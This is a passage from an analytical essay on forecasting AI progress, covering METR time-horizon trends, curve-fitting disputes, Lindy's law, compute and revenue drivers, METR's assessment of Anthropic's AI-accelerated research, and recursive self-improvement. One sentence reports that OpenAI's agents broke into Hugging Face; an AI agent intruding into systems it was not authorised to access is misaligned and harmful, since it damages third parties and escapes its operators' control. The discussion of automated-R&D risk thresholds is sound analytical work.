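The second error counts 25 times as much as the first when errors are measured in minutes, but the first counts about 35 times as much as the second when they are measured in doublings. A curve fitted in minutes mostly follows the last few systems and doesn't have to fit the years when time horizons were a few seconds or minutes. METR's exponential has to match the whole period, so it will usually fit worse than such a curve when both are scored in minutes.

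METR's measure of fit is insensitive to recent departures from the trend. Its exponential curve accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, but the time horizon grew several thousandfold over the period measured. If the last two or three systems had reached only half the time horizon the curve predicts, the percentage would hardly have changed.

Ge and colleagues say that the comparison "is not fair". They also acknowledge that they judged the curves on the same 15 points they used to fit them, and that their models have more adjustable numbers than METR's, which makes a close fit easier. They consider it plausible that base ability and reasoning multiply each other, but they have not validated this, and their model leaves out other sources of progress. They still regard continued exponential growth as a real possibility. They say they aimed to show how fragile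 the exponential forecasts are, and they do not claim to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

The argument reappeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, under the bolder title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract is nearly the same, with an added call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### What later systems showed

Eleven days after the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. After a correction in March, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval starting at five hours. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what it can measure reliably.

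These results rule out a ceiling of 200 minutes about as firmly as METR's data allow. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, and GPT-5's time horizon was 55% longer on the new set. Raising the ceiling by the same 55% would put it at a little over five hours. That is just inside the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, but the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is three times the raised ceiling.

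The base-and-reasoning model is harder to refute, because it predicted almost the same growth as METR's exponential until July 2026. In the model, base ability is more than halfway to its ceiling by 6 June 2026 and reasoning is halfway, so their product is at least a quarter of its maximum and can rise at most fourfold after that. If it doubled every four months, it would reach that limit by about February 2027. Newsroom America reported that METR's November update showed continued exponential growth. This counts against an immediate plateau, but the model could still allow five months of such growth after the inflection point.

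Higher ceilings also remain possible. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 hours would be only about 16% below its matching exponential at a time horizon of 16 hours, a gap far too small for METR to detect. AI systems on that curve would never reach a 50% chance of completing a month-long task.

A single high reading is equally weak evidence of acceleration. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, recounts how Claude Mythos Preview led to excited talk on X that AI was "taking off". Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* was more cautious. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at a 50% success rate, but well within the confidence interval, and on the trend or slightly below it at 80%. Todd used Anthropic's own capability index to estimate a time horizon of about 40 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, longer than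 any task METR had. He concluded that one such point should have little effect on the best estimate of the trend.

### Predicting results the curves haven't seen

A fairer way to compare curves is to fit them to older data and see how well they predict newer data. A curve with many adjustable numbers can fit even the chance variations in the older data, but this doesn't improve its predictions if those variations don't recur.

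Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a test of this kind from April 2026. The test covers four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which AI systems write machine-learning code.

Epoch tried eight curves on each measure. One was a straight line, another was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third allowed one break in the line. The other five, including an exponential and a hyperbola, curved upwards, some gently and some steeply. Because Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, a straight line on that measure means that the horizon in hours grows exponentially, and an exponential means that its growth rate also grows exponentially.

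Epoch first fitted each curve to early data, which ended in January 2024 for the time horizon. It used the curve to predict the later results, then added one more observation to the early data and repeated the process. It ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. It also checked whether the top-ranked curve changed when it removed individual observations or prepared the data in other ways.

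The two separate lines did best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started higher than other models and improved about two to three times as fast. Several upward curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fit its data best. Systems get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in training. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and Epoch warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. Naam found a similar gap in OpenAI's data on its internal work. From June to October 2026, the length of real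 tasks that its systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart had suggested.

Epoch set out to test whether progress had accelerated, and none of its eight curves has a ceiling, so we can't learn from its results whether a plateau is coming. Epoch, like Ge and colleagues, attributes the recent gains to reasoning models. Epoch's second line keeps rising indefinitely, but Ge and colleagues expect the effect to wear off.

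A change in the index would also take time to detect. In Epoch AI's list of record scores, GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June. The scores differ by 0.8 points, but each is uncertain by about three points in either direction.

Another reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, does include a curve with a ceiling. It compares four curves for how ability, measured on a logarithmic scale, might change over time. All four fit METR's newer results about equally well but give very different dates for reaching a time horizon of 125 years.

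| Growth in the time horizon | Average date for 125 years | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Superexponential, quadratic | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Superexponential, power law | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | – |

The ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the human times as exact. The analysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. Because the analysis was Bayesian, it started from an assumed range of dates and adjusted that range to the evidence. The range hardly changed, so the data contained almost no information about the date.

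In a reply, Kwa pointed out that METR has results back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that the exponential and a slightly superexponential power law would fit the full period best. When the author added the older results, the four curves still fitted about equally well. All four fitted poorly around 2024, where the data have a visible kink that a single smooth curve can't reproduce.

### From a doubling time to a date

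Even forecasters who are sure that growth is exponential must choose which years to include. On its newer tasks, METR found a doubling time of 89 days for systems released since 2024 and 131 days for those released since 2023. For the whole period since 2019, it found about 197 days, using older results for the earliest systems. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on METR's results up to April 2026, gives nearly the same figures for the two longer periods, with 129 days since 2023 and 188 days since 2019.

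Kwa equates a month of work with 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes. In January 2026, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. Reaching 10,020 minutes from there requires growth by a factor of about 31, which is almost exactly five doublings. The last column of the table starts instead from Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 with a time horizon of 12 hours, which leaves 3.8 doublings.

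| Systems included | Doubling time | 167 hours, starting from Opus 4.5 | 167 hours, starting from Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 | January 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 | June 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 197 days | July 2028 | February 2028 |

When the projection starts from Claude Opus 4.5, the choice of years used to fit the trend moves the date by 17 months. The date also depends on that system's time horizon, which METR estimated at between 170 and 729 minutes. With a doubling time of 131 days, the lower figure gives January 2028 and the higher one April 2027. METR's correction in March 2026 reduced recent time horizons by up to 20%, which would delay the dates in the Opus 4.5 column by at most two months.

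The shorter periods are closer to the present, but they contain fewer systems and give more weight to the least certain results. The longest period has more data, but it averages over the point where progress apparently sped up. METR's original trend pointed to a month-long time horizon in 2030. The newer data bring that date forward by at least a year and a half in every row.

These dates also assume that the doubling time stays constant. Suppose the next doubling takes four months, and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last, the same time, or 10% more. Starting from 320 minutes, five doublings lead to a month of full-time work, and fifteen lead to nearly 90 years.

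| Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 15 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 16 months | 2 years 8 months |
| The same | 20 months | 5 years |
| 10% longer | 24 months | 10 years 7 months |

The same difference moves the first milestone by eight months and the second by almost eight years. Over the first few doublings, the three cases are so close that METR's measurements could hardly distinguish them.

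The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a parameter of this kind, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", in its forecasting model. Kwa writes in his note for METR that there is little data on what its value should be, and that changing it can move the model's date for the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

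## How long the trend can be expected to last

METR's measurements don't show whether the next ten doublings will take longer than the last ten, so forecasters need other evidence to judge how long the trend will last. Some use only the age of the trend or the history of other technologies. Others model what drives the progress: computer chips, money, electricity, data, better algorithms and, increasingly, AI's own work in AI research.

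### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander would rather understand the process behind a trend than guess from its age. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it can predict when an epidemic will level off. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that AI forecasters know how data centres work and what they cost, but don't know why more computation keeps producing better systems, or whether it might stop. When forecasters really don't understand the process, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

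He illustrates it with a geyser. If a sign says the last eruption was 100,000 years ago, a visitor has little reason to expect one within the hour, because that would mean she had arrived at the very end of a very long cycle. If it says ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is likely.

The rule follows from assuming that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life and know nothing else about it. Let a be the trend's age today and T its total length. The fraction of its life that has passed, a/T, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend will outlast some length x only if a/T is smaller than a/x, so

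P(T > x) = a/x

for any x greater than a. This is a Pareto distribution. Alexander dates the trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old in 2026. The chance that it lasts at least nine years is 7/9, and the chance that it ends within the next two is 1 − 7/9, or 22%, which is the figure he gives. It has an even chance of reaching 14 years, so the median forecast is seven more years.

Alexander also says that a process will continue for as long again "on average". Under this assumption, that is true of the median but not the mean. The mean remaining duration is infinite, because extremely long trends are unlikely but long enough to outweigh everything else in the average. It equals the area under a/x from a upwards, and the area up to any length x is a × ln(x/a), which grows without limit as x does.

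For the mean remaining duration to equal the trend's age, the chance of survival has to fall faster, as (a/x)². That mean is then seven years, but the median is only 2.9 years. The chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, nearly double the chance under the other reading of the same sentence. Alexander wonders what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

The starting date makes a larger difference. The next table uses the simpler formula.

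| Trend dated from | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of ending within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 years | 18% | 36% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 71% |

By Alexander's own rule, a trend's age is measured from when it last changed shape. The trend in METR's data sped up around 2024, which is a good argument for using the last row. Lindy's law doesn't distinguish speeding up from slowing down, so the 50% is the chance that the present pace will change in either direction by 2028.

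Alexander supports the rule with examples of forecasts that predicted flattening too early. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would soon level off, but deployment continued to grow at the same rate. The United Nations made the same mistake about countries with falling birth rates, where it kept projecting that the decline would soon slow. Alexander writes that South Korea's decline may finally have stopped last year, but Colombia's and Chile's continue.

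He also describes a trend that ended, the rise of the airspeed record. It rose through three or four generations of engine, from propellers to turbojets and finally ramjets. As each type approached its limit, the next replaced it, until ramjets reached about 3,500 km/h. The record still stands because nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop anything faster.

Alexander chose the solar and birth-rate forecasts as examples of notorious mistakes. They are good evidence that experts can announce the end of a trend many years too early, but we can't infer from them how often this happens. To estimate that, we need a larger set of trends chosen without regard to their outcome.

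### The record of other technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used historical data on 53 technologies whose costs tended to fall exponentially, each at its own rate. They forecast later costs using only the data available at earlier dates, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. A single formula described the size of the errors well across the technologies.

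A forecaster can treat the logarithm of a cost as a random walk with drift. Every year it changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation σ. In the simplest version, the shocks are independent. The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes, then extends it τ years ahead.

Her forecast can be wrong because of future shocks and because she has misjudged the drift. Over τ years there will be τ new shocks, each with variance σ², which together contribute τσ². Her estimate of the drift contains the average of m past shocks, which has a variance of σ²/m. She multiplies that estimate by τ, and multiplying a quantity by τ multiplies its variance by τ², so this error contributes τ²σ²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add up:

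variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

For forecasts much shorter than the record, most of the error comes from future shocks. When the forecast is as long as the record, future shocks and the misjudged drift contribute equally, and for longer forecasts the misjudged drift contributes more.

The same formula can give a rough idea of how far to trust METR's trend line. This estimate assumes that the number of times the time horizon doubles each year has a standard deviation of one. That round number is plausible because the pace was about 1.9 doublings a year over the whole period since 2019 and about 4.1 since 2024. With seven years of data, a forecast one year ahead has a variance of 1 + 1/7 = 1.14, so its typical error is 1.07 doublings, or a factor of 2.1. Five years ahead, the variance is 5 + 25/7 = 8.57 and the typical error is 2.9 doublings, or a factor of 7.6.

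| Data used | Typical error 1 year ahead | Typical error 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | Factor of 2.1 | Factor of 7.6 |
| 2 years | Factor of 2.3 | Factor of 18 |

"Typical" here means one standard deviation, so about a third of outcomes would lie further from the forecast. At the long-run pace of 197 days per doubling, 2.9 doublings take about 19 months. A forecaster who used all seven years of data could easily place a milestone a year and a half too early or too late, even if the trend never broke. A forecaster who used only the two fast years would be barely less accurate for next year but much less accurate for 2031.

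These errors are probably too small. Farmer and Lafond's full model allows successive shocks to be correlated, so that fast years following other fast years add up instead of cancelling out. AI progress since 2024 looks like such a run of fast years. The model also assumes a constant drift, so it can represent a run of bad luck but not a permanent halt, which is what Lindy's law is meant to estimate.

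Technologies with the same trend can differ greatly in predictability, so the steepness of a trend line alone doesn't show how predictable a technology is. In the data behind *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the costs of cars and of phthalic anhydride, a chemical used to make plastics, both fell by about 7% a year, but the yearly variation was about three times as large for the chemical. With 20 years of data for each, the formula gives a typical five-year error of about 12% for cars and almost 50% for phthalic anhydride.

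The same paper tested whether it helps to model a cause of the decline. The generalised Moore's law relates cost only to time, while Wright's law relates it to the total quantity produced so far, on the idea that manufacturers learn from experience. The errors of the two methods were highly correlated. When extending the trend over time went wrong, forecasts from Wright's law usually had similar errors, even though in these tests they used information about future production that nobody has in advance.

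### One S-curve after another

The airspeed record rose for decades, although every type of engine had a limit, because new types replaced old ones. Many people who expect AI to keep improving think that new techniques will likewise take over when old ones level off.

Suppose each technique contributes a logistic curve with a ceiling ten times as high as the previous one's, and a new technique arrives every two years. If σ(t) is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and t is in years, the total is

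f(t) = … + σ(t) + 10σ(t − 2) + 100σ(t − 4) + …

Two years later, every term has moved along one place and is ten times as large as the term it replaces, so f(t + 2) = 10 × f(t). The total grows tenfold every two years for as long as the series continues, even though every technique stalls.

Suppose the three techniques have ceilings of one hour, ten hours and 100 hours, and nobody finds a fourth. The total levels off at 111 hours. Until shortly before then, the chart looks almost the same as it would if a fourth technique were on its way, because a new logistic curve adds very little at the start. A long and steady record is evidence that researchers have found successors at regular intervals so far, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee another one, and in aviation the series of successors ended.

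Reasoning models were the latest such successor in AI. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in October 2025 that mathematics and science scores had risen sharply that year, largely without larger training runs. They concluded that researchers probably have more clever techniques left to discover and that capabilities are more likely to keep improving than to plateau. The example shows that progress can come from sources other than ever larger training runs. It is weaker evidence about when the next technique will arrive, because it is only one case.

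*METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. By contrast, it expects growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many solutions and learns from the ones that succeed. While reinforcement learning uses a small share of a company's computing power, the company can increase that share very quickly by shifting chips from other work. Going from 1% to 50%, for example, would be a 50-fold increase without any new chips. After that, the share can at most double before it reaches all of the company's computing power, and further growth depends on buying more.

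In METR's November results, time horizons were still growing exponentially. That does not fit an early slowdown, but the forecast could still prove right by the end of 2027. Its reasoning remains useful for judging any sudden acceleration, because some of the speed may come from a reserve that developers can use up only once.

### What drives the progress

Forecasters who model the causes of the trend usually start with effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose computation grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows twelvefold, and that a capability index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If a chip shortage then cut the growth of computation to twofold a year, effective compute would still grow sixfold. The index would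 rise at ln 6 / ln 12, or 72%, of its former pace.

In this simple model, a single shortage slows the trend but does not end it. The actual slowdown could be larger, because researchers also need computation to test new algorithms. With fewer chips, they would run fewer experiments, and algorithms would improve more slowly too.

Buying chips takes money, and Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so the combined rate rises towards tenfold even if neither company's growth speeds up.

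No company can grow like this for long. If combined revenue were $100 billion a year and grew eightfold annually, it would exceed the world's economic output, somewhat over $100 trillion, in less than three and a half years. At the 2024 growth rate, it would take about six years. Lindy's law suggests that the capability trend will last seven more years, but revenue cannot keep growing this fast for all of them. When growth in spending slows, either better algorithms will have to make up the difference or capability will improve more slowly.

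Electricity limits how many chips a company can run, and new power supplies take time to build. Data also looked like an obstacle, but Alexander points out that researchers keep inventing ways to generate more. He does not say how long they will keep doing so. He reports that forecasters who study these inputs closely think developers can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years.

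METR looked for such constraints from inside Anthropic and found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computation for training and experiments that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But in passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, METR wrote that it was not confident in this assessment and that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis.

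Developers and governments could also slow the trend on purpose. During METR's visit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. A causal model has to include such decisions, which are hard to predict from engineering data. Aviation's speed record stopped rising for a comparable reason, since nobody wanted a faster aircraft enough to pay for one.

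### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI's own contribution to research may be the most important change to the causes of progress. On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of this contribution at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR accepted no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

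Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on computation, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, the volume of code and spending on AI agents. It withheld some information it considered too sensitive. In return for access, Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose where they depended on the redacted material.

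METR estimates that Anthropic's progress became 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR's possible explanations, according to Bot Mutiny, are that Anthropic's early scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The figure is the later growth rate divided by the earlier one, so a low earlier rate raises it. A later rate of 19 points a year is 1.9 times an earlier rate of 10, but only 1.4 times an earlier rate of 13.6. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index may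 exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

METR estimated a factor of 1.9, higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5, partly because METR could include unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. Anyone who extends a line through released models is therefore using data several months old, when a few months may matter a great deal.

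METR estimates that overall progress on well-specified tasks is twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the reason, and it guesses that AI's help accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading of that guess, if the pace has exactly doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR calls the guess substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

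Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, those who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity is not the same as the speed of a whole company.

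The two figures are compatible if AI speeds up only part of the work. If it makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If AI makes 55% of the work (s) go 12 times as fast (k), the work as a whole goes about twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the whole would go only 2.2 times as fast, because people would still need as long as before for the other 45%.

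The volume of code is another indirect measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this figure and found that under all of them researchers had more than doubled their output, provided that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. For example, if research output were proportional to the cube root of the code written, eight times the code would mean twice the output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The assumption about quality is weak because AI systems can write a great deal of code that nobody needs.

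Anthropic had published a lower estimate in August, saying that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher value plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and two is far smaller than the uncertainty in either, but "not yet two" and "about two" leave readers with different impressions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report understated the acceleration.

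The redactions make METR's conclusion difficult to weigh. Outsiders can examine the index, but its range of 1.1 to 2.9 is consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR's narrower judgment depends on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen, and they are unsure how to interpret much of it. METR had some reason to resist the conclusion, since Mowshowitz says its team did not expect a substantial acceleration when it began. He adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

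### OpenAI's more modest figures

OpenAI's November report on its own research is less dramatic. On the company's internal version of the Epoch index, its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. That is 17% faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year for the best systems since late 2024, though some of the gap may arise because the two versions of the index differ. Both periods begin after the first reasoning models appeared, so the comparison would miss any acceleration those models caused.

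AI use inside OpenAI has grown much faster than that. According to the ixbt.com article, the company's agents now do the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from half a day. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. OpenAI estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, though some of that gain may reflect a change in which tasks researchers delegated.

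An 11-fold increase in agents' working time has therefore coincided with at most a small increase in the pace of the index. Some of the benefit may not have reached finished models yet, since the heaviest use is only weeks old. But the agents' hours can also include failed attempts and work that people have to redo. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that the rise in research activity does not by itself establish faster scientific progress.

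OpenAI also asked 101 research employees what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output were proportional to its size, losing 40% of its staff would reduce output as much as losing agents that multiplied it by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The same calculation for computing power gives 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Output probably rises less than proportionally with either, so both figures are probably too high, and the trade was hypothetical. Even so, these answers imply a much smaller benefit than the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's employees reported.

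The important ideas still came mostly from people. OpenAI's specialists in safety and post-training credited people with every key idea they named behind the company's latest two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Post-training is the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour. Some who worked on the initial training said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher believed he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

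### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

If better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI, progress might keep accelerating. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Like a plateau, it would end the present trend, but by making progress faster than the trend predicts.

In a July 2026 note for METR, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a paper that models how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. In a simple version of the problem, each doubling of capability makes research f times as fast, but the next doubling takes b times as much research as the last one, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. Each doubling then takes b/f times as long as the one before.

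In these examples, the first doubling takes 12 months. If b is 1.2 and f is 1.5, each doubling takes 80% as long as the last, so any number of doublings takes less than 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months in total. If b and f are equal, five doublings take exactly 60 months. If b is 1.5 and f is 1.2, only three are complete by then. AI makes research faster in all three cases, but an explosion occurs only in the first, where AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems. Evidence that AI makes research faster is therefore not enough to predict an explosion.

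METR's finding is relevant here because the index already reflects the slowdown from problems becoming harder. If AI caused most of a doubling in pace, its help more than made up for the rising difficulty over the past year. But Anthropic's other resources did not stay fixed. METR found that training computation had not grown any faster than before, but it may still have grown a great deal. A self-sustaining loop would have to keep accelerating even without that growth.

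Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. She also thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold that its safety policy calls dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the main assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed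 its early-warning threshold by then.

Much depends on whether the speedup compounds. Suppose Anthropic now makes two years of progress at the old pace every year. It will make six years' worth in the next three years if that rate stays constant, but about 20 if the rate doubles every year. METR compared two periods, one before October 2025 and one after, and the single ratio it obtained is consistent with both cases. A third period of similar length would help distinguish them, but by the end of it the faster course would already have produced almost three years of progress at the old pace.

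The formula for partial speed-ups gives a reason to doubt that the rate can double indefinitely. If AI did 80% of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only five times as fast. Going faster would require AI to take over some of the remaining 20%, which at OpenAI probably includes the choice of ideas. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the company said in September that tasks that are hard to automate could constrain progress as they take up a growing share of researchers' time. It also said that computing power could become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink, because agents that design experiments in minutes still have to wait for chips to run them.

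## Why a rising score does not say which abilities will appear

However fast AI research moves, forecasters still have to work out which abilities a future score implies. Developers of language models have faced this problem for years. They can predict a new model's average error accurately before they finish training it, but some of its abilities still surprise them.

### Predicting the average error

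A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Its loss on a token is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero if that probability was 100%, about 0.7 if it was 50%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%. The average loss over many tokens falls very regularly as developers use more computation.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a test of this regularity. Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code, which was not in the training data. It used the formula

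L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the amount of computation and c is the loss that would remain however much computation the company used. OpenAI estimated the constants from models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and the prediction was very accurate.

OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to predict how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. These predictions were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. Nobody can measure a success rate that is close to zero, so the method works only for problems that even the small models sometimes solve. On another task, Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

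*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) had described the same combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities a year earlier. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than six billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compare the loss to a seasonal average, which is easier to predict than the weather on a particular day.

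The average hides such changes because each ability affects very little of the text. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to an addition problem, and the model's probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 80%. Its loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.2, but its average loss falls by only 0.00004. A forecaster could predict the average loss to three decimal places without knowing that the model was about to learn addition.

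### Fifty steps in a row

An ability can also seem to appear suddenly when a task has many steps and one mistake ruins the result. If a system gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n steps right with probability p^n.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average mistakes in 50 steps | Chance of getting 10 steps right | Chance of getting 50 steps right |
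|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 5 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 99% | 95% |

As accuracy on each step improves, mistakes fall steadily, but success on the 50-step task stays rare until accuracy is very high. Going from 80% to 90% halves the mistakes, yet the system still fails the task almost every time. Going from 95% to 99% turns a system that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds.

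A forecaster who knows the steps in a task can predict a jump in the success rate. Suppose a task has 50 steps that must all be right, and each tenfold increase in computation halves the error rate per step, from 10% to 5%, then 2.5% and 1.25%. The success rate on the whole task rises from 0.5% to 8%, 28% and 53%, and the forecaster could calculate the last two figures after measuring only the first two models. But Barak (2023) points out in *Emergent abilities and grokking* that we often don't know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until we have solved it. He concludes that even if we could predict a model's loss perfectly, we might not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the computation can't.

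Real tasks also differ from the formula because a system can sometimes repair its mistakes. A system with a 95% success rate per step that notices and repairs half its mistakes has an effective rate of 97.5%, which raises its chance of completing 50 steps from 8% to 28%. So getting better at checking its own work could produce a jump in the tasks a system completes, even if it made as many mistakes as before.

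### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) introduced this definition and listed dozens of examples. On a typical chart, scores are no better than chance until models reach a certain size, and then rise sharply. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody can predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

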